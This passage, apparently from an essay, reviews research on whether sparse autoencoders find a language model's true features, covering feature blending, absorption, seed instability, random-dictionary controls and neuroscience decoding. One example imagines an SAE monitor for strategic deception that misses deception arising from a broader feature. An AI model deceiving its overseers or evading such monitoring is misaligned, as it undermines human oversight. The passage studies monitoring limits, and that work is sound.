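| a and b | (1, 1) | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| b alone | (0, 1) | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The true dictionary has to leave out one feature whenever both features are present. The blended dictionary has a direction for the combination and makes an error only when b occurs alone, because it reconstructs b as (0.5, 0.5). Its reconstruction error is therefore one-eighth of the true dictionary's. With all biases at zero, the blended dictionary's explained variance is 0.85, while the true dictionary's is −0.18, which is worse than always guessing the average activation.

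This problem comes from limiting the SAE to one active latent. If it can use two, the true dictionary makes no errors, while the blended one still can't rebuild b alone, because that would take (1, 1) minus (1, 0) and ReLU rules out negative weights. But a bigger SAE can have the same problem. With three latents, it can have directions for a, b and the blend, and rebuild every activation perfectly using one latent each time. The true dictionary needs 1.4 on average, so the dictionary with the superfluous direction does better on the usual measures.

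Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same problem in SAEs they trained. They generated artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features in a 100-dimensional space. The features varied in strength, some tended to occur together, and about 11 were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. With an L0 of 18, some latents did, but many were still correct.

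The SAE with the low L0 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so the SAE had not simply failed to find the best solution. In a smaller experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE from the correct answer and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that answer. Each latent took on a little of any feature that tended to occur with its own, and a negative amount of any feature that tended not to.

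Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and favouring those with less error at the same L0. In these experiments, researchers using that comparison would reject a perfect dictionary at any L0 below the true one. They couldn't use reconstruction error to find the right L0 either, because allowing more active latents generally lowers the error.

In real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested indirectly whether latents mix features. If latents are clean, most of their directions should overlap little with an arbitrary activation, since most features are absent from it. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Known concepts were also easiest to detect from a few latents at around that L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may well be mixing features.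 The figure of 200 is less certain, because on one layer of Gemma the overlap stayed low over a wide range of higher values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, so there may be no single L0 that suits every latent.

### Feature absorption

Blends can arise even when reconstruction error is zero. Suppose feature p is "starts with the letter L" and feature c is the word "lion", so c occurs only when p does. The network's activations are p + c for "lion" and p for other words starting with L. The dictionaries {p, c} and {p, p + c} both reconstruct these activations exactly, but {p, c} needs two latents for "lion" and {p, p + c} needs only one. If "lion" made up half of the words starting with L, the average L0 over those words would be 1.5 for {p, c} and 1 for {p, p + c}.

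An L1 penalty also favours the blend. If p and c have length 1 and are at right angles, the total activity for "lion" is 2 with {p, c}, but only √2 ≈ 1.41 with p and a blend of length 1. So reconstruction error does not distinguish the two sets, and the pressure towards sparseness favours the wrong one.

This is called feature absorption because the latent for the specific feature absorbs part of the general one. The latent for the general feature p still has the right direction, but it does not activate on "lion". Someone who looked at the inputs that do activate it might label it "starts with L" and miss the exception.

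Even among equally sparse dictionaries, exact reconstruction does not determine the direction of c. When c is present, the network's activation p + c can also be written as 2p + (c − p). The dictionary {p, c − p} therefore reconstructs every activation exactly with the same number of latents, as does {p, c − λp} for any positive λ. In these dictionaries, at least, each latent is active on exactly the same inputs as the feature it stands for, so the data can determine when a feature is present without determining its direction.

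### Different seeds, sizes and training data

Without a list of a model's true features, researchers can still check whether different SAEs agree. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a prerequisite, because if repeated training runs give different dictionaries, they can't all have found the one true set. But agreement doesn't show that the runs found that set, since every run in the example with a and b could learn the same blend.

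Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

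Only 42% of latents were shared between training runs on the small model Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents still had clear meanings, so being easy to interpret doesn't show that a latent would appear in another run.

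The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the number of latents grew. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many separate low points where training can end.

The similarity threshold of 0.7 rules out nearly all chance matches, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles. But it would accept the blend (1, 1)/√2 as a match for either a or b, since the blend has a similarity of 0.707 to both. Latents that match may therefore still differ in ways that matter.

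Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They checked each latent's decoder direction against the other 95 runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, though these SAEs were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

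The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions from different runs lay largely in the same subspace, even though the directions themselves differed. Sums of one limited set of directions could largely produce those from either run. This counts against the idea that unstable latents are pure noise. But by the researchers' measure, the unstable directions spanned about 60% of the available dimensions, so finding a shared subspace is a much weaker result than finding the same features.

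The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents lowered the smaller SAE's error, so they carried information it lacked. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other latents raised the error when added because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had, so they had to replace existing latents instead.

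Some latents in the larger SAEs looked like combinations of several latents from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do it with only one active. These combined latents are like the superfluous blend in the example with a and b.

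The idea was tested by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which had 49,152 latents. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four parts on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The parts are suggestive, but they explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. They are also SAE latents themselves, so the same doubts about whether latents are real units apply to them.

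Reconstruction can also be good long before the dictionary stops changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million, using three language models and four SAE designs. By 25 million tokens, replacing the original activations with the reconstructions generally preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as it did with 500 million, at least on a lenient scale that measures the damage relative to setting the activations to zero.

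For one design on Gemma-2-2B, however, the share of latents that matched the full-data SAE by Paulo and Belrose's standard was only 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For another design, the share rose from 28% to 47%. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. This would be an unlikely coincidence unless the runs had the same starting weights. If they did, runs with different starting weights might agree even less.

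### The case for one underlying set

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that all this variation is compatible with a single true set of features. Their first theorem extends the older uniqueness results to dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most K features, and every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer than K latents at a time, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some activations.

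They explain the idea with an analogy to words. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". But that person would also need a word like "nosidewalk" to describe a tree on its own, so "tree" and "sidewalk" would be more useful. The varied strengths matter too, because one blended direction can rebuild a and b exactly only in a fixed proportion. My two-feature example would therefore work less neatly if the strengths varied.

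Another of their theorems covers SAEs too small to hold every feature, which reconstruct only approximately. With a suitable L0, such an SAE should still recover the most common features, and a larger one should recover more of them. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, though simulated SAEs did much better than this guarantee.

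Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for principal component analysis.

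They also found signs that absorption can reverse. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to 96% of the inputs that start with "ab" and to most others that start with "a". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent responded to only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because a more specific latent responded instead. In the largest SAE, the corresponding latent responded to 95% of them, and there was also a separate latent for "ab". The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at a time as the largest, which suggests that a low L0 was the main cause.

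These results are more compatible with Paulo and Belrose's than they first appear. A small SAE mostly has room for common features, which tend to reappear in larger SAEs. Large SAEs add many rarer latents, and these plausibly cause much of the disagreement between runs. The second premise may therefore be roughly right for common features, given enough latents and a suitable L0. But the matches again depend on the threshold of 0.7, and agreement could partly reflect structure in the text (see *Tests with known features, random dictionaries and untrained networks*). The embeddings are also the models' final outputs, so the pattern may not hold for activations in the middle of a language model.

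### Equally valid descriptions

Another response is to accept the variation and deny that it is a problem. Leask and colleagues suggest that SAEs of different sizes describe activations at different levels of detail, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. Paulo and Belrose similarly see a dictionary as a useful way to divide activation space into categories, which one can divide further. For example, the same text can be correctly described as being about Einstein or about a famous German scientist.

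This is convincing when one can translate between the dictionaries without loss. The values of the latents for p and p + c determine the values for p and c, and the same goes for the nine coloured shapes and the six separate colours and shapes. It is less convincing for SAEs that differ only in their random seed, since they have the same size and don't obviously differ in detail. If they merely use different axes within the same subspace, the individual latents are arbitrary, even if the subspace is real.

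The response also doesn't cover the blend of a and b. When b occurs alone, the blended dictionary's reconstruction includes half of a, even though a is absent. This is a mistake rather than a coarser description, yet that dictionary has the lower average reconstruction error. A good reconstruction therefore can't show whether a dictionary is one of several valid descriptions or is wrong.

Even where the response succeeds, it establishes only that the dictionary is one of several good ways to describe the activations, which means abandoning the second premise. These descriptions may not explain equally well what the network does next. Suppose a later neuron responds to every word that starts with L. The dictionaries {p, c} and {p, p + c} both rebuild the activations perfectly, but only {p, c} has a latent that matches what the neuron responds to.

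## Tests with known features, random dictionaries and untrained networks

Researchers have no list of a language model's real features to check against. They can instead run the same procedure on artificial activations whose features they chose, or in a setting where the network's features can't be found at all.

The second approach is a null test. If a high score is evidence that an SAE found the network's features, a control that couldn't have found them should score much lower. If the control does just as well, the score isn't evidence that the SAE found the features, though it may have. A clear gap shows that the SAE learned something the control lacks, but that might not be the network's features.

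### Artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) the correct number of latents and target L0. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries.

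When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

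In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The reconstructions could still be decent because the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. TopK therefore describes a typical activation better than one would expect from 43% recovery, but a researcher looking for a rare feature would probably miss it.

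The test is also demanding because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B typically used one active latent for every 14. Earlier tests usually had only about twice as many features as dimensions, and SAEs did better on them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated one such test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and found that the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly, as long as it had enough latents and the L1 penalty was in the right range.

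Independent features are another simplification, so Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial activations with correlated features. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 and a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 100 had almost the same explained variance, 0.897 and 0.891. But the TopK SAE matched the true features more closely, with an average similarity of 0.64 between a true feature and its closest latent, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

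### Random dictionaries on real activations

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built three controls that each restrict what an SAE can learn. The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, so only the thresholds and directions can change. The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value.

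They trained all versions on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, and compared them on four measures. The first is explained variance. The second is interpretability, for which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The third, probing, measures how well a single latent, chosen from the whole dictionary, detects a concept such as positive sentiment. Guessing scores 0.5 on both interpretability and probing. The fourth, causal editing, swaps latent values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Its score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

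The table shows three of the measures for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
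| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability on Gemma, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs, so the usual measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures rather than of SAEs.

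"Match" overstates some of these results. The headline comparison uses the best control for each measure, so its 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and its 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. Across both models and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

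Probing and interpretability scores depend on which inputs activate a latent, and an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn this through its encoder. Freezing the encoder is therefore the stricter control for these measures. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, so interpretability does separate learned activation patterns from random ones. Probing separates them much less well, with scores on Gemma of 0.64 for the frozen-encoder SAE and 0.72 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

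We can learn little about any of the SAEs from their editing scores on Llama. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but leaves all the others alone. One JumpReLU control on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. On layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.72, while the frozen decoder scored 0.55, which is not much better than changing nothing. Editing therefore does distinguish learned directions from random ones on that layer.

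The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random control. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions has a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The latents are therefore extremely unlikely to align closely with the features, but training can still move them substantially toward the features. A latent's direction can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its similarity to the feature is then 0.6, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

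Even much smaller movements raise the scores considerably. With a limit of 0.95, the learned part can be at most 0.31, but explained variance on Gemma reaches 0.69, compared with 0.43 for directions fixed at the same kind of random start. This closes about 60% of the gap to the fully trained SAE. The editing score rises from 0.56 to 0.68. The soft-frozen SAE's results therefore don't show that random directions would do as well as learned ones, but they do show that an SAE can score highly even though none of its latents points closely along a feature. High scores are therefore not enough to infer that an SAE has found the right directions.

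Other tests separate trained and random dictionaries more clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity. On matching tasks with biomedical terms, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The random version did worse than the model's unprocessed activations on every task.

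*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matching latents from separately trained SAEs have the same effect on image models. Removing a latent and removing its match changed the model's output in nearly the same way for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. When the second SAE had random directions, this held for no pairs. That result was almost guaranteed, though, because removing contributions that point in different directions rarely changes the output in the same way.

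### Untrained networks

A random dictionary is still applied to the activations of a trained model, so its latents can pick up what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues randomized the model instead. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. They also tested the models with their original weights from before training. As a control, they gave a trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, drawn afresh each time the token appeared.

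They trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 on 100 million tokens of text and had a language model describe 100 latents from each. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomized models. Randomization lowered the interpretability scores more in small models.

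Trained and randomized models differed in what their latents responded to, although the average scores did not show it. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy stayed low in randomized models but rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties.

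Several interpretability researchers made a similar point in replies to the paper, collected in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. A latent for a single token is the easiest kind to describe, so an SAE with many of them can get a high score without finding anything interesting. Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's SAEs, blamed the evaluation method and expected latents from random networks to look much worse when inspected. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already found that many latents from a randomized one-layer model responded to single tokens, and they couldn't find sensible descriptions for the rest.

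Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later changed the title to attribute the problem to the metrics, and in the revised paper they say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They recommend using random networks as a routine control.

One reason random networks produce interpretable latents is that they can preserve structure in their input. Suppose an input x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where D contains the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

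Wx = (WD)z

The output is a sum of new directions with the same sparse code z as the input. An SAE that recovers z from the output therefore gives us information about the input, but not about the purpose of W.

Random layers may even make activations look sparser. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise and inputs built from sparse features through a small random network with a non-linear step. SAEs could describe the outputs for the noise almost as sparsely as the outputs for the sparse inputs, so a sparse, accurate description doesn't guarantee that sparse features produced the activations.

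In an earlier chess experiment by Karvonen and others, by contrast, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues cite this result, and their explanation is that meaningful concepts in language are often rare and tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't show up sparsely in the input. If so, testing on text makes random networks look better than they are.

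### Structure in the data and structure in the model

A trained layer can also pass on structure that the model never uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its computations use. In one of their examples, a model takes two numbers as input. Every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the model treats the numbers as unrelated. Someone studying the activations would find the curve and might think it mattered to the model. Since a model with limited capacity can't learn every relationship in its data, Chughtai and Bushnaq expect real activations to contain many that it doesn't use.

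A model's own computation can also create structure that later layers don't use. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe ten neurons whose weighted sum approximates x². The next layer uses only that sum, but training an SAE on the ten neurons doesn't favor finding it. In a simpler case, the next layer adds two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), to get |x|. The activation is (3, 0) when x is 3, and (0, 3) when x is −3. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs every activation perfectly with at most one latent active, and the latents clearly mean "positive" and "negative". Yet the next layer gets 3 in both cases, so the sign of x doesn't affect its output.

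Heimersheim (2024), in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, imagines an SAE trained on the activations of a model playing strategy games. The SAE finds a latent for strategic deception, but only because the deceptive moves in those games cluster together. The model itself uses a broader feature for power dynamics. Anyone who monitored the model with this latent would miss deception that came from the broader feature in other situations.

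The best reply is that trained networks adapt to the structure of their data. Training a language model to predict text rewards learning any pattern that helps, so a pattern strong enough for an SAE to find is often one the model has learned too. The rise in entropy across the layers of trained models supports this, because random networks given the same text didn't show it. Heimersheim accepts that a concept common in the training data is probably one the model uses, but doubts that this always holds. A pattern can account for much of the variation in activations without helping to predict the next token.

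Comparing trained and untrained networks can't settle whether a model computes with a given latent. Latents for single tokens appear in both, but a trained model surely uses the identity of its tokens. And a latent that appears only after training could still be a by-product, like the sign of x in the network that computes |x|.

Activations alone also can't show what a network computes with. Suppose a second network has the same two neurons, but its next layer subtracts them instead of adding them, which gives x instead of |x|. The two networks have identical activations, so the same SAE fits both, but only the second uses the sign of x. Telling them apart requires looking at the next layer's weights or changing the activations and checking the output. Replacing the activations (3, 0) with (0, 3) leaves the first network's output at 3 and changes the second's from 3 to −3.

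The equivalent test in a language model would change what a latent represents and check whether later layers respond as its meaning predicts, and more than they do to a control change of the same size (see *Reconstruction error and what later layers read* and *What ablating or steering a single latent shows*). Heimersheim proposes a related challenge, in which someone without access to the dataset has to tell five real SAE features from five made-up ones with similar properties. If the model computes with the real features, its weights or its response to a single prompt should be enough to identify them. Chughtai and Bushnaq would rather use information about the model's computations when choosing the features, for example by using several layers at once or the weights. They doubt that any public method, in its basic form, yet handles all of their examples.

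## Decodable but unused information in the brain

Activity can contain information that nothing downstream uses, like the sign of x in a network that only computes |x|. Neuroscientists have debated whether this happens in the brain since decoders became popular in the 2000s. Information is decodable if an observer can read it from recorded activity with a fitted model, and it is used if altering it in the activity would change what later stages compute.

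### The decoder's dictum

Many decoding experiments use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Suppose a person in the scanner sees vertical stripes on some trials and horizontal stripes on others. A linear classifier multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the trial "vertical" if the total is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on some of the trials and test them on the rest. If the classifier labels the test trials more accurately than chance, orientation is decodable from those voxels.

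Classifiers can find patterns that averaging hides. If two voxels have activity of 10.1 and 10.0 for vertical stripes, and 10.0 and 10.1 for horizontal ones, their average is 10.05 either way. But a classifier with weights of 1 and −1 gets 0.1 for vertical and −0.1 for horizontal, so the sign of the result identifies the stripes.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, examined what researchers conclude from such results. They identified a common assumption, which they named the decoder's dictum: if someone can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information. The dictum therefore leads from decodable information to used information. They reconstructed the reasoning behind it as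 four premises:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from neural activity, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it, because the rest of the brain has to do so.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about what caused it, in a format the system can use.
4. A linear classifier works enough like the brain's own way of reading its signals that the brain can use whatever the classifier can read.

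The first two are hard to deny, and the third is a common view of representation, so most of the controversy is about the fourth. One argument for it is that a neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough, so a single neuron could in principle do what a linear classifier does. The fourth claim would also explain why the brain needs so many stages of visual processing. The signals leaving the eye already contain everything that vision can use, but not in a form that one neuron could read. If a linear classifier can read an object's category from a later area, then the earlier stages seem to have put the category into a usable form.

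Researchers already reject the same argument for powerful non-linear decoders, which could extract almost any property from almost any visual area. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. A classifier uses any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Even if a neuron could compute a particular weighted sum, there may be no neuron that does. In the two-voxel example, the subtraction works even if no cell compares those two pieces of tissue.

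Decoders can sometimes extract information that no cell in the brain could. De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, point out that cells in V2, the next visual area after V1, receive input from only a small region of V1. Decoders applied to fMRI often combine signals from all of V1.

Even in V1, whose response to orientation is among the best understood in the brain, it is unclear what the classifiers pick up. The columns of cells that share a preferred orientation are at most about as wide as a typical voxel. The classifiers may be detecting voxels that happen to contain slightly more cells of one preference, a gradual change in preference across the whole of V1, or the effect of the striped image's edges. V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum is correct here, but possibly for the wrong reason.

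A related method tests whether the brain encodes a set of stimulus features by predicting brain activity from them, but the prediction can succeed even when the brain doesn't encode those features. In a simulation, the 17 binary digits of each number from 0 to 99,999 stood for brain activity, and the number's five decimal digits were the features. A linear model learned to predict the binary digits from the decimal ones on 90% of the numbers. For the remaining 10,000, the predicted pattern was closer to the correct binary code than to about 70% of the others on average, where guessing would give 50%.

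The binary code contains no decimal digits, but the two codes are systematically related. For example, the first of the 17 binary digits is 1 for numbers from 65,536 upwards, and you can nearly always tell from the first decimal digit whether a number is that large. So a set of features can predict activity well above chance even if the activity is in a different code.

### High accuracy and links to behaviour

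Ritchie and colleagues use visual motion to argue that the dictum fails even when it is limited to the areas where decoding works best. Most cells in V5/MT+ respond selectively to the direction of motion, and neuroscientists agree that the area specializes in it. Fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet one fMRI experiment decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+, probably because fMRI responses in V1 have a slight direction-related bias that those in V5/MT+ lack. Decoding accuracy therefore depends on how cells are arranged within voxels, as well as on what they respond to.

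A failure to decode information is equally hard to interpret. In one part of the macaque brain, individual neurons respond differently to different faces, but a classifier using fMRI data could not tell the faces apart.

A better defence of the dictum adds evidence from behaviour. If decoding works better when a person answers correctly, the decoded information may well have contributed to the answer. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, tested this while people sorted shapes into categories. They could decode the category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognizing objects. The pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones only in the later area. They concluded that the brain reads out only some decodable patterns.

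The result shows that decodable patterns differ in how they relate to behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about which patterns the brain uses. Greater attention could have strengthened the pattern in the later area and separately improved the answers. The brain may also use the shape information in early visual cortex, since the later area depends on input from there. Early visual cortex could have processed the shapes equally well on correct and incorrect trials, with the mistakes arising afterwards.

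Ritchie and colleagues accept that predicting behaviour helps, but argue that it is not enough. An area may carry information that the brain doesn't use, perhaps because it is in the wrong format, but that correlates with information the brain does use. They would rather test a psychological model of how people use the information. Theories of decision-making predict faster responses to clear cases than to borderline ones, and in two experiments, people did categorize an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary. This is a better test because it checks the format of the information as well as its presence. But the result is still a correlation, and an area that merely received a copy of the relevant activity could produce it too.

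Neural activity can carry much more precise information than behaviour reveals. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex while the animals looked at striped patterns. They used a linear decoder to classify whether each pattern was tilted more or less than a reference angle. With recordings from primary visual cortex, the decoder was right 75% of the time when the angles differed by 0.35°. Mice trained in another laboratory to report such differences needed about 29°, almost 100 times as much.

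Neither the type of pattern nor the animals' arousal explained the difference. The information also reaches later visual areas, where the threshold was 0.37°. Stringer and colleagues concluded that the limit lies in how the rest of the brain reads visual cortex. They also found that variation in V1 activity couldn't account for variation in the mice's choices in a discrimination task.

These recordings show that a brain can carry far more detail than a given task uses. As the researchers note, the mice may use the extra detail for something other than reporting angles, perhaps as a first step in another computation. The experiment therefore shows only that the information goes unused in this task. It may still be useful to the mouse, and one might expect evolution to remove information that an animal doesn't need.

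### Four dimensions of representation

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for a representation into four kinds. In its notation, s is the feature of interest, n is any other feature, and r is the neural response. H(s) is the entropy of s, or how uncertain its value is before r is known. The mutual information I(s;r) is how much knowing r reduces that uncertainty. H(r|s) is the uncertainty about r that remains once s is known.

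Suppose apples are ripe or unripe (s) and large or small (n), with all four combinations equally common, and a group of neurons has a different pattern of activity for each combination. Ripeness then has 1 bit of entropy and the neural response has 2.

| Dimension | Meaning | Measure | Value for the apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The response carries information about the feature | I(s;r) / H(s) | 1/1 = 1 |
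| Specificity | Changes in the response are mostly due to the feature | I(s;r) / H(r) | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Invariance | For a given value of the feature, other features make no difference | 1 − I(n;r\|s) / H(r\|s) | 1 − 1/1 = 0 |
| Functionality | Later processes use the information | Effect of changing the response | Unknown |

Decoders measure sensitivity. A perfect decoder shows that sensitivity is 1, while an imperfect one gives only a lower limit, because another decoder might do better. In this example, a decoder can always recover ripeness from the neurons' activity, but that activity also depends on size. If the neurons instead had only two patterns of activity, and these matched the apple's ripeness 90% of the time, the sensitivity would be 0.53.

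The first three measures depend only on the apples and the neural response, so they can't show functionality. An animal that eats only ripe apples and one that eats only large apples could both have these neurons, but only the first uses the information about ripeness. Similarly, identical activations couldn't distinguish the network that computes x from the one that computes |x|.

Watching what the animals eat would help, but it wouldn't settle whether they rely on these neurons. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area that receives spillover activity from the neurons that guide the choice but has no influence on it. The area's activity would reflect ripeness and predict whether the animal eats, and could even predict the animal's mistakes, but changing that activity wouldn't change the behaviour. Passive recording also can't rule out that some unrecorded activity drives both the recorded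 neurons and the behaviour. The most direct test is to change the neural response while keeping the stimulus and the task the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Stimulating and silencing neurons

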